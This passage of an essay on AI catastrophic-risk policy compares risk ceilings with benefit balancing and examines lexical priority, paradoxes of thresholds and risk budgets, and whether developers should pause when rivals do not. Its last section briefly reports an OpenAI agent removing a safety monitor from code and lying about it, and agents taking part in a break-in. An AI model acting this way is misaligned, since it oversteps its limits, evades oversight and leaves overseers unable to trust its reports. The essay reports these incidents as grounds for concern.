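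Safety regulators often advise that benefits should not count once a risk exceeds the unacceptable level. Koessler and colleagues read this as advice about applying a limit, and argue that whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits. Shipping regulators have tried to do this systematically. They calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would be hard to apply to AI, because a scientific discovery may be worth far more than any company earns from it.

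A company can also weigh benefits after it has set its thresholds. If new estimates suggest that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk, Koessler and colleagues say the company might still leave it unchanged, either because the capability brings substantial benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. The second reason is sensible while the estimates are so poor, but the first turns the ceiling back into a balancing rule, because it lets a company knowingly exceed its risk threshold for a useful capability.

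They also suggest a safer arrangement, in which a company that exceeds a risk threshold must notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to refuse permission. This would allow exceptions without leaving the decision to the people who want to release the model. They think regulators have better incentives than companies and more legitimacy to set the thresholds. To make it harder to produce a conveniently low risk estimate, they suggest asking different assessors about different steps toward harm, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it.

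The case for a ceiling does not establish how high it should be for AI, and other industries offer little guidance. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

HSE's figures were meant for plants that endanger their workers and neighbours. If a model had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone within a year, each person's risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's limit for the public. A model at that limit would still cause 800,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. The Dutch nuclear regulator lowers the permitted probability in proportion to the square of the number of deaths. Applied to eight billion deaths, its formula would permit a yearly chance of less than one in 10<sup>22</sup>, which no developer could demonstrate. Whoever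 sets a ceiling for AI will have to judge afresh how bad a global catastrophe would be and how much AI is worth.

### The price inside a ceiling

Supporters of balancing object that every ceiling contains an unstated price for catastrophe. In the three-option example, a developer that refuses to move from restricted to general release gives up 80 units to avoid 0.25 percentage points of risk, which makes sense only if a catastrophe costs at least

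80 / 0.0025 = 32,000 units.

However, a ceiling does not imply the same estimate of a catastrophe's harm in every decision. Suppose general release offered 1,000 units of benefit instead of 100. The ceiling would still forbid it, but balancing would justify the refusal only if a catastrophe did at least 392,000 units of harm. The same developer accepts restricted release, which has a benefit of 20 units and a risk of 0.05%. Balancing would justify that choice only if a catastrophe did no more than 40,000 units of harm. No single estimate of harm fits both decisions, so the ceiling cannot be equivalent to a balancing rule.

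A supporter of balancing will say that this is worse, because the developer accepts a poor trade-off and rejects an excellent one. The combined rule fixes only the first problem. Below the ceiling, the developer has to state how much benefit it requires for a given amount of risk and refuse anything that fails this test, so it no longer accepts poor trade-offs. It still rejects good ones above the ceiling. With the required benefit set at 20,000 per unit of risk, it knowingly gives up 30 units by refusing general release.

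The best reason for setting a risk ceiling and balancing below it is that people can weigh the risks and benefits once, when they set the ceiling, and then leave it alone. Some consequentialists hold a general version of this idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains, they judge rules by their consequences, and then judge each act by whether it follows the rules.

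For example, suppose a regulator expects many cases like the three-option example, with a catastrophe counted as a loss of 20,000 units. When developers estimate the risk of general release at 0.3%, they are usually right, and the ceiling reduces net value by 30 units. But sometimes the true risk is 1%. General release then has an expected loss of 200 and a net value of −100, while restricted release is still worth 10, so the ceiling raises net value by 110. The ceiling is worth having if the true risk is 1% in more than about 21% of these cases.

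A careful developer could get the same result by balancing if it raised its risk estimate to allow for its past mistakes. But it would have to make this correction each time it decided whether to release a finished model, with its own revenue at stake. A regulator that sets the ceiling in advance makes the correction once, without a financial stake in the release.

HSE's limits already reflect this sort of general weighing. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000, although it tolerates a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for the public from large industrial plants. One reason is that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little, while making changes where people already live near a plant can be expensive. The cost of keeping the limit influenced where HSE set it, but a builder cannot have the limit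 reconsidered by promising especially good houses.

A ceiling set in this way should change as evidence improves. Regulators could review it every few years, or after a major discovery about risk. But if a developer can request a review whenever one of its models fails the test, the ceiling gives little protection against biased estimates.

### Prohibitions that give way in extreme cases

Some defenders of absolute limits would deny that a ceiling comes from a calculation. They may hold the deontological view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. *Deontology and the Arbitrary* distinguishes the demand to maximise whatever has value from the sense that people ought or ought not to do certain things. Exposing everyone in the world to a serious danger without their agreement could be one of the things people ought not to do.

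The strictest version of this view forbids such acts whatever happens, which is hard to accept when keeping the rule would lead to disaster. Many people think it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save one stranger, but hesitate if it would save a city. Threshold deontology is meant to account for both reactions. As the philosopher Tyler Cook explains, it allows people to break a moral constraint to prevent consequences that are bad enough to pass a threshold. Below that threshold, the constraint holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good than harm.

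HSE's upper limit, which can be exceeded only for exceptional reasons, has much the same structure. An AI developer might similarly have to respect the 0.1% ceiling unless doing so meant forgoing a benefit of at least 10,000 units. General release at a 0.3% risk would then be forbidden for any benefit below 10,000 units, even though a balancing rule would permit it for a benefit of 100. At 10,000 units, the developer could go ahead.

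One objection is that nothing important changes between 9,999 and 10,000 units of benefit. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) responds to the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, who worries that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". In his view, they rescue the theory from devastating counterexamples but have no basis in it. If people's rights explain why 9,999 units are not enough, it is unclear why one more unit should override them, and if the total benefit is what matters, it should have counted from the start.

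One reply is that a line can be necessary even when its exact position is arbitrary. A country needs a voting age, for example, even though nobody becomes mature on their eighteenth birthday. HSE also makes the change more gradual by expecting more and more spending on safety as a risk approaches the limit. An operator just below the limit already has to give risk much more weight than its monetary value would suggest, so the jump at the limit is smaller, though it remains.

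These replies work for a regulator that needs a usable rule. They do not answer Alexander's deeper question of why a right should give way at all, and someone who believes it is always wrong to make people bear such a risk has no reason to accept the exception.

With AI, the exact ceiling matters less than who applies it. If the cures Amodei hopes for could justify exceeding the ceiling, a developer could exempt almost any advanced model by describing it as a step towards them. An exception on the British pattern would be harder to abuse, because the developer would have to show that a particular model was needed to prevent a particular, greater harm, and somebody outside the company would have to agree.

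### What each side keeps

Defenders of absolute limits most want a ceiling that a developer cannot argue its way past once a model is ready. The compromise can give them this, as long as benefits affect the ceiling only when an outside body sets it or grants a rare exception. It also stops developers from taking risks below the ceiling for trivial benefits, which a ceiling alone would allow. But defenders have to admit that benefits helped decide where the ceiling is. Those who object to any trade between benefits and catastrophic risk give up that principle, though they keep most of the protection.

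Supporters of balancing can count benefits in every decision below the ceiling. When the risk is above it, the ceiling often only delays a release. In the earlier example, a year of safety work brought the risk of general release below the ceiling and more than doubled its net value, which should satisfy both sides.

A risk ceiling and benefit balancing will conflict over a technology that promises enormous benefits and has a risk that nobody can reduce. In one version of Jones's model, AI that brought rapid growth and halved mortality would justify a 29% chance of extinction. A ceiling high enough to permit that risk would be useless for every ordinary AI model, and a ceiling of 0.1% would rule out nearly all the benefits that, by Jones's calculation, people should want. In that case, the compromise only determines who must choose. In Britain, that would be Parliament and the public.

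## Whether absolute priority for avoiding catastrophe is coherent under uncertainty

Critics often call absolute limits incoherent. They may mean that putting the avoidance of catastrophe first, known as lexical priority, leads to contradictory preferences. Or they may mean that the preferences are consistent but useless, because benefits never affect a decision or because the resulting rule forbids every option. Lexical priority is not contradictory. The practical objections are stronger, though some of them also apply to risk ceilings and to balancing risks against benefits.

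### Four axioms

Economists and philosophers usually judge consistency by expected utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a result about anyone whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms. We can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The axioms are:

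- Completeness: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when each comes as part of a gamble, with the same chance of the same third outcome.
- Continuity: if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

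Giving lexical priority to avoiding catastrophe violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Let A be a release that brings 100 units of benefit and no catastrophe, B holding the model back, and C a catastrophe. Continuity requires that a gamble between A and C be better than B if the chance of C is small enough, perhaps one in a trillion. Lexical priority ranks B above the gamble whenever the chance of C is greater than zero.

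Someone can break an axiom without contradicting themselves, and philosophers disagree about which axioms rationality requires. Many reject even completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) works broadly within von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework but lets moral theories violate continuity, so that they can prohibit particular trade-offs.

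### Hausner's ordered lists

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what expected utility theory looks like without the continuity axiom. Each outcome gets an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. To compare two options, we compare the first numbers on their lists and turn to the second only if the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.

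For a developer that puts avoiding catastrophe first, a catastrophe scores −1 in first place and anything else scores 0. Benefits go in second place. The average score in first place is then minus the probability of catastrophe, and the three options from the earlier example look like this:

| Option | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted release | −0.0005 | 20 |
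| General release | −0.003 | 100 |

Holding back ranks first because its first number, 0, is the highest. The other two axioms that might cause trouble are transitivity and independence. The ranking is transitive for the same reason that alphabetical order is. To test independence, suppose a coin toss decides between general release and one of the other two options. The list is (−0.00175, 60) if the other option is restricted release and (−0.0015, 50) if it is holding back. The coin toss with holding back still ranks higher, because −0.0015 is greater than −0.00175.

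*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg, 2009) proves that a person's preferences fit such a list if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, are continuous among ordinary outcomes, and rank the slightest chance of a higher good above any amount of a lower one. The list can have more than two places, as in Herzberg's military example, where nearly everything should be risked to win a war and all supplies should be risked to conserve manpower. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had recognised that utilities of this kind were possible.

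Lists also avoid the mistake of treating a catastrophe as an infinite loss, which makes lexical priority look worse than it is. An infinite loss multiplied by any nonzero probability is still infinite. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three drugs, each of which will cure a fatal disease but may itself kill the patient. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20% for the first drug, 1% for the second and almost zero for the third. If death is an infinite loss, all three drugs have the same expected value and the doctor may choose any of them. With lists, the doctor has to choose the third.

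So the charge of formal inconsistency fails. A developer could follow lexical priority and never contradict itself.

A ceiling does worse on the axioms, although it looks more moderate. Suppose a developer under a 0.1% ceiling takes the permitted option with the largest benefit. It prefers no release to general release, which has a 0.3% risk. Now suppose a random draw gives a one-in-five chance of general release and otherwise no release. Before the draw, the risk is 0.06% and the expected benefit is 20 units, so the developer prefers the draw to no release. This violates independence, because the draw only mixes the option the developer preferred with the one it refused.

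Developers are unlikely to release models by lottery, but not knowing whether a model is dangerous has the same effect. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a model has a flaw that creates a 0.3% risk of catastrophe, and otherwise no risk. Without testing for the flaw, the developer faces a 0.06% risk and may release the model for 100 units of benefit. If it tests, it has a one-in-five chance of having to hold the model back, so its expected benefit falls to 80 and the ceiling gives it a reason not to test. For a developer that weighs risk against benefit and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 50,000 units, a free test raises expected net value from 70 to 80, because the developer can hold the model back if it finds the flaw. Anyone who sets a ceiling therefore has to require thorough testing as well.

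### Benefits that never decide anything

The condition that makes lexical priority consistent also makes it hard to follow in practice. In another of Smith's examples, a friend has a headache, and driving to a pharmacy for painkillers carries a one-in-10-million chance of killing someone. If preserving life has lexical priority over curing headaches, you must stay at home, even if a million friends have headaches.

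Almost everything an AI developer does shifts the chance of catastrophe slightly, including hiring an engineer or publishing a safety paper that might give someone a dangerous idea. Suppose a developer can release one version of a model with a 0.05% risk and a benefit of 20 units, or another with a 0.05001% risk and a benefit of 2,000. Lexical priority requires releasing the first. The difference in risk is one in 10 million, far too small for any evaluator to detect, so errors in the estimates would in effect determine the choice. Two options will almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so the second number on Hausner's list, the benefit, will almost never affect the decision.

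This objection defeats strict lexical priority as a practical rule, but it doesn't apply to a risk ceiling. Both versions have a risk below 0.1%, so a developer with that ceiling may choose the one with a hundred times the benefit.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that the problem affects both absolute moral duties and the view that no quantity of minor pleasures can make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. On that view, a donor should give to an art school before helping poor people whose lives are barely worth living, if the school has any chance of producing a masterpiece. Almost anyone might produce one with enough training, so all charity would go to art. By the same reasoning, a society that gave lexical priority to preventing extinction would spend on little else, apart from what it needed to sustain the effort.

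Huemer sees two ways an absolutist can weaken the prohibition. The first is to apply it only when the forbidden result is certain. But no developer will ever be certain that a model will cause a catastrophe, so the prohibition would never apply. The second, which is close to a risk ceiling, is to choose a threshold probability above which the prohibition is absolute and below which benefits can count.

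Some absolutists try to avoid the problem by forbidding only intentional harm. A bomber pilot may not know whether civilians will die, but he can know that he does not intend to kill them. Huemer doubts that this works even for pilots, because a person can be unsure whether the people he means to harm are innocent. For AI, a ban on only intended catastrophes would avoid the problem but permit almost every reckless release, because hardly any developer intends a catastrophe.

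### Acts permitted singly and forbidden together

A threshold creates its own problem, which *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) illustrates with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is setting it off on purpose. If he is, shooting him may be justified. If he has no idea of the danger, he is innocent, and an absolutist who forbids killing the innocent must let the ten die.

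Suppose the absolutist permits shooting a skier when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%. Two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an 8% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is permissible, whatever happens to the other. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or 15.4%, so shooting both is forbidden.

A developer under a 0.1% ceiling can get into the same position. It plans ten releases, each with an independent 0.09% chance of catastrophe. Each is below the limit. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is

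1 − 0.9991<sup>10</sup> = 0.896%,

almost nine times the limit. If the ceiling applies to the whole programme as well as to each release, the developer may make any of the releases but not all ten.

The principle at stake, which Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", is that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it should be right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one act changes the effect of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires might make a bomb safe, while cutting both would set it off. The ten releases are different because each adds its own risk regardless of the others.

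The risks from real releases may not be independent. If one undetected flaw in a company's training method causes all the danger in all ten models, they will fail together or not at all, and the total risk could be as low as 0.09%. If models can work together to cause harm, the total could be higher than 0.9%. A developer would therefore need to know how its models' risks are connected before adding them up.

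Huemer finds a mirror-image problem with duties to do good. A donor has $20,000 and could support two struggling artists at $10,000 each. Each gift's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly too low for it to take priority over helping the poor. Both gifts are therefore wrong when judged separately, but right when judged together, because their combined chance passes the threshold. A safety budget could run into the same problem. If a company had to fund any project that cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, it could turn down two projects that each cut the risk by 0.09 points, even though it would have to fund them as a package.

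This charge applies to ceilings but not to strict lexical priority, under which a developer would reject all ten releases as long as holding back was safer. A defender of the ceiling can avoid the paradox by applying the limit only to single releases, but that leaves the total risk without a limit.

### Ignoring very small risks

Smith explores a different solution, developed from Lee-Stronach's work. It keeps lexical priority but lets people ignore any outcome whose probability is below a small threshold. If the threshold is one in 5 million, the drive to the pharmacy no longer counts as risking a life, so the benefit of curing the headache can determine the choice.

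But whether an outcome is below the threshold can depend on how we describe it. Suppose you pick a pill at random for a friend from 10 million pills, of which one is poisoned and the rest are painkillers. The chance of picking the poisoned one is one in 10 million, and you may ignore it. Now suppose ten are poisoned. If your friend being poisoned counts as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, and you must not hand over a pill. If being poisoned by each particular pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and you may ignore them all.

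A company can divide up the risk from a model in the same way. If a model had an independent 0.09% chance of causing a catastrophe through each of the three capabilities that OpenAI tracks, each risk would fall below a 0.1% limit, but the total would be 0.27%. The limit therefore has to apply to the total risk from all routes, including those nobody has categorized yet.

Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. Picking one of the ten poisoned pills is unlikely, but it is no more abnormal than picking any other pill, so how the outcome is described no longer matters. This test seems hard to apply to frontier AI, where people have little experience of what is normal.

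### Limits for each person

In 2008 Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that duties not to harm are owed to each person separately, so the threshold should apply to each possible victim. Each skier has an 8% chance of being an innocent victim, which is below the 10% limit. Shooting both doesn't raise that chance for either man, so the paradox disappears.

Huemer objects that a limit for each person takes no account of how many people are in danger. He imagines a soldier with three ways to end a just war, each of which would save far more lives than it cost, under a 10% limit on anyone's risk of wrongful death:

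- Shoot the brother of the enemy leader, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- Bomb a building with 500 people in it, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent.
- Let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

Under the rule, the soldier may not shoot the brother, because the brother's risk is slightly over the limit. But the soldier may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying.

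For a global catastrophe, the reply fails whether or not this objection succeeds. It works for the skiers because they are different people. Huemer mentions in passing that the paradox returns when two acts endanger the same person, though he grants that such cases are rarer than cases with different victims. With frontier AI, acts that endanger the same people are the normal case, because everyone alive is exposed to all ten releases. Each person therefore has a 0.896% chance of dying, so a limit of 0.1% per person forbids the programme, as a limit on the total would.

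### Benefits with an upper limit

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer their critics without leaving orthodox expected utility theory. One way is to put an upper limit on the total value of lesser goods. Curing more headaches would always be better, but each cure would add less value than the one before, and the total could never be worth as much as a life.

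Applied to AI, the idea produces something close to a ceiling on risk. Suppose a catastrophe does 20,000 units of harm and the total benefit of all the conveniences AI could bring can never exceed 20 units. The break-even risk is then at most 20 / 20,000, or 0.1%. A developer that only weighs benefits against risks would reject any riskier release, however convenient the model was, and its preferences would satisfy all four axioms, including continuity.

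It would also avoid Jackson and Smith's paradox. If the first release has a benefit of 19 units and a risk of 0.09%, its expected loss is 18 units, so it is narrowly worth making. A second release can add less than 1 more unit of benefit but adds another 18 units of expected loss, so it is not worth making once the first has gone ahead. Huemer's principle does not apply here because it covers only cases where the permissibility of one release does not depend on the other.

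It is hard to decide which benefits have an upper limit on their value. Wealth may well have one, as it does in some versions of Jones's growth model. It is much less plausible that saving lives stops mattering once enough people have been saved, and cures for disease are the benefit developers promise most often. An upper limit can justify giving catastrophe avoidance absolute priority over benefits like office software, but it does little to justify refusing a cure for cancer.

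Huemer recommends replacing the duty's absolute priority with a large but finite weight, *W*. A probability *p* of violating the duty then has a weight of *p* × *W*. This is the balancing rule with a very large weight on avoiding catastrophe.

### A risk budget and who may spend it

The simplest reply to the paradox is to accept it. If what matters is whether a catastrophe ever happens, permission for one release should depend on how much risk people have already taken. Regulators apply this kind of rule to radiation workers by limiting the total dose a worker may receive in a year, so a task that was acceptable in January may be prohibited in December.

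Huemer argues that this reply becomes absurd when people act often enough. Suppose courts may never take more than a certain risk of punishing an innocent person, and they convict defendants only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that limit. After millions of trials, they will almost certainly have punished someone innocent. A limit on the total risk across all trials would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice.

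That objection is much weaker against a limit on AI catastrophe. A society has to hold trials, and it can survive a wrongful conviction and try to compensate the victim. It may not survive an AI catastrophe. Companies also release only dozens of frontier models, while trials number in the millions. When an event can happen only once, most people would want to limit its total probability anyway.

His other objection is harder to answer: somebody has to decide whose risks count towards the total. If a jury must count only its own earlier verdicts, one jury may convict at a 95% probability of guilt while another, which took a 4% risk in an earlier trial, needs 99%. If it must count everyone's verdicts, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country.

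AI developers would face the same choice between separate and shared budgets. With separate budgets, an old company that had used up its budget would have to stop while a new one with the same model could go ahead, and a company could get a fresh budget by splitting in two. With a shared budget, each company's releases would reduce what every other company may do. That seems less strange for companies than for juries, since a fishing boat may already have to stay in port because other boats have caught the season's quota.

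Suppose governments allow all developers together a 1% risk of catastrophe over ten years. Eleven independent releases at 0.09% would bring the total to 0.986%, and a twelfth would exceed the budget. There are several ways to share it out, none of them comfortable:

- First come, first served rewards the companies that move fastest, which is the behaviour a limit ought to discourage.
- Equal shares among the twenty Seoul signatories would give each a risk of 0.05% for the whole decade, too little for even one release at 0.09%.
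- An auction would favour the companies that expect the highest profits, and profits may be a poor guide to benefits for society.
- A regulator could award shares to the releases that offer the most benefit for the risk. It would then be balancing below a ceiling on behalf of the whole industry.

The last arrangement makes the best use of the budget, but it needs an authority that every developer obeys, and none exists.

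A risk budget also needs a time period. If governments renewed a 1% allowance every ten years, the total risk would keep growing. If they never renewed it, they would eventually have to forbid all further releases. They could avoid both results by halving the allowance each decade, but developers could then keep releasing models only if they made them safer at least as fast as the allowance shrank.

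### When holding back is dangerous too

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power to avoid a meltdown may burn more coal, and a regulator that delays a drug to avoid side effects leaves sick people untreated. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook the others.

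The same can happen with AI. If an engineered pandemic is a real threat and the developer's model would help detect one early, then holding the model back also carries a risk of catastrophe.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Expected benefit | Net value if a catastrophe costs 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.4% | 0 | −80 |
| Restricted release | 0.15% | 20 | −10 |
| General release | 0.3% | 100 | 40 |

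Strict lexical priority can handle this case, because the developer compares the options and chooses the least risky one, restricted release. A 0.1% ceiling forbids all three options, and if the developer then holds back by default, it ends up with the most dangerous one. Sunstein's objection therefore applies to the ceiling but not to strict lexical priority, whereas the problem with tiny differences in risk applied only to strict lexical priority.

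A ceiling can meet the objection with a second clause that requires choosing the lowest-risk option when every option exceeds the limit. HSE's exception for avoiding a greater misfortune has a similar purpose. The Seoul commitments have no such clause. They treat not building a model as the safe default and limit only what the company itself does, which is reasonable when holding back is safer. Such a clause also gives a developer a reason to exaggerate the dangers of holding back, so someone else should check the developer's estimate of those dangers.

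In the same book, Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for the worst risks, especially those to which nobody can assign probabilities. He accepted that in such cases it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided people consider the risks on all sides, including those that precautions create.

The objections hit strict lexical priority and ceilings in quite different places:

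| Objection | Strict lexical priority | Ceiling rule | Repair for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks independence and rewards ignorance | No | Yes | Require testing before the limit is applied |
| Tiny differences in risk override every benefit | Yes | Only at the limit | Treat estimates near the limit with a margin of error |
| Permits acts singly but not together | No | Yes, if the limit also covers the total | A shared risk budget |
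| Lets developers split one risk into several | No | Yes | Add up every route to catastrophe |
| Forbids every option when inaction is risky | No | Yes | Choose the least risky option |

Strict lexical priority has only one of these problems, but fixing it would mean changing the rule. A ceiling has more problems, and a regulator could write down most of the fixes.

### Expected losses without limit

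Balancing benefits against risks has to pass the same tests as absolute priority. It can break down if extreme outcomes do not become rare fast enough as they become worse, because the expected loss can then be infinite. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed this for climate change.

For example, suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a loss of 2,000, a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a loss of 4,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 unit to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the probability instead fell to a quarter of its previous value each time the loss doubled, the additions would be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and the total would be 2.

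Weitzman argued that people learn how extreme the outcomes can be from limited data, which leaves too much probability on the worst ones. He also assumed, as is standard in economics, that each further loss hurts more, without limit, as people approach having nothing. Together these imply that society should pay almost any price to avoid the danger. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under these special conditions.

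If the conditions do hold for AI, balancing turns into the absolutism its supporters reject. No finite benefit can exceed an infinite expected loss, so the rule forbids every release. If holding back could lead to a similar range of disasters, every option has an infinite expected loss and the rule can't rank them, just as the doctor could not rank the three drugs.

The usual remedy is to cap the loss, but then the result can depend on the cap, and nobody can observe which cap is right. In the example above, the expected loss is 11 units if the worst possible loss is about a million and 21 if it is about a billion, so a release with a benefit of 15 passes only under the lower cap.

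Weitzman's result affects a ceiling on expected loss, because no release could satisfy that ceiling if the expected loss were infinite. It also affects a ceiling combined with benefit balancing, because a release below the ceiling still has to pass the balancing test. A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe alone is unaffected, because it ignores how bad the catastrophe would be.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

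*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) proves that extreme stakes cause trouble for both sides. In the paper's story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Every exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the man has a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that works with a probability of less than one in 10<sup>21</sup>, so he almost certainly dies that night.

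Someone who ranks such gambles has three choices, all of which Beckstead and Thomas find unattractive. They can be reckless and accept the whole series, giving up something excellent for a tiny chance of something vast. They can be timid and refuse one of the exchanges, even though it adds only a tiny risk and the reward can be as large as they like. Or they can give up transitivity, preferring each ticket to the one before it but not the last ticket to the first.

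The same choice arises with bad outcomes. Suppose a catastrophe would prevent 10<sup>28</sup> future lives, which is fewer than some estimates of how many people could live if humanity settled the stars. Reducing its probability by one in 10<sup>20</sup> would save 100 million lives on average. A developer that balanced risks and benefits by the expected number of lives saved should therefore let 99 million people die for certain in exchange for that reduction, even though it is too small for anyone to measure. A balancing rule can lead to this kind of recklessness whenever the possible loss has no upper limit.

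Some philosophers defend that result. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* begins with a choice between saving one life for certain and creating a tiny probability of infinitely many future lives. A balancer who finds recklessness unacceptable can cap the loss instead, as in the reply to Weitzman, but a cap on value leads to timidity. Once a disaster is near the cap, making it vastly worse adds little to the loss the balancer counts, so the balancer will accept the worse disaster in exchange for a very slight reduction in its probability.

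A ceiling on probability is timid in much the same way. A 0.1% ceiling forbids raising the risk from 0.1% to 0.1001%, however large the benefit, and the larger the benefit it rejects, the more weight it implicitly gives to avoiding a catastrophe. If the ceiling covers every event that kills at least a million people, it also permits a 0.09% chance of human extinction while forbidding a 0.11% chance of an accident that kills exactly a million. Separate, stricter limits for worse catastrophes would reduce this second problem, though each new limit would have its own sharp cutoff.

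A ceiling is timid, but that doesn't prove balancing is better, because any transitive balancing rule must be timid or reckless. A reckless rule fails at probabilities such as one in 10<sup>20</sup>, which no test of a model could establish, whereas a 0.1% ceiling can fail on an ordinary release whose risk is just above the limit.

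## Whether a developer should hold the line when competitors cross it

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, partly because it could not count on its rivals to pause too. In the introduction to its policy, it argues that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses to add safeguards while others continue without them, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused.

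The Seoul stop clause applies whatever rivals do. Making the duty to stop depend on them is reasonable only if most of the following is true:

- Rivals will go ahead anyway.
- They are less careful.
- A company at the frontier can make the others safer.
- Its own progress does not make the others go faster.

### Whether rivals would go ahead, and how carefully

Lawfare quotes Anthropic calling its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. Recent behaviour gives this some support. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero", as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken steps since September to slow down but have kept releasing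 frontier models, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (Actualno).

None of this shows a rival crossing a limit that another company was keeping. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it considers that situation likely enough to prepare for. Rivals also sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September.

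Timing also matters to the claim that a rival would build the capability anyway. If the rival would reach it a year later, holding back delays its arrival by a year, and Amodei's own case for slowing down depends on how much safety work can be done in a year or two. Amodei worries most about authoritarian states, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also argues in his November essay that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A company with a lead like that should use it up before it sets a limit aside.

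Every frontier company can find reasons to think its rivals are careless. In September, two Google DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a worrying decline in the transparency of its reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). In October, OpenAI said that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

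These are good reasons to worry about OpenAI, but outsiders know about the October lapse because OpenAI disclosed it, and a company that disclosed nothing would look safer. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which of its own competitor commitments applies. Without that information, a company that wants to go ahead can easily assume that its rivals are less careful than it is, though the companies can't all be right about this.

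### What a place at the frontier buys

Amodei calls his theory of influence the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with some customers and the press.

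He is hardly impartial, but there is outside evidence of Anthropic's influence. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on those frameworks.

However, Anthropic did not need to lead to have this effect, since it published its framework when most people considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the strongest model. Amodei accepts in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent when the company setting the example isn't leading, though less powerfully. His argument therefore depends on how much extra influence a company gets from leading, which nobody has measured.

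Williams and Freund think a pause would also have influenced others, because it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have pushed them to deal with the collective problem. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic publishes a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then goes ahead.

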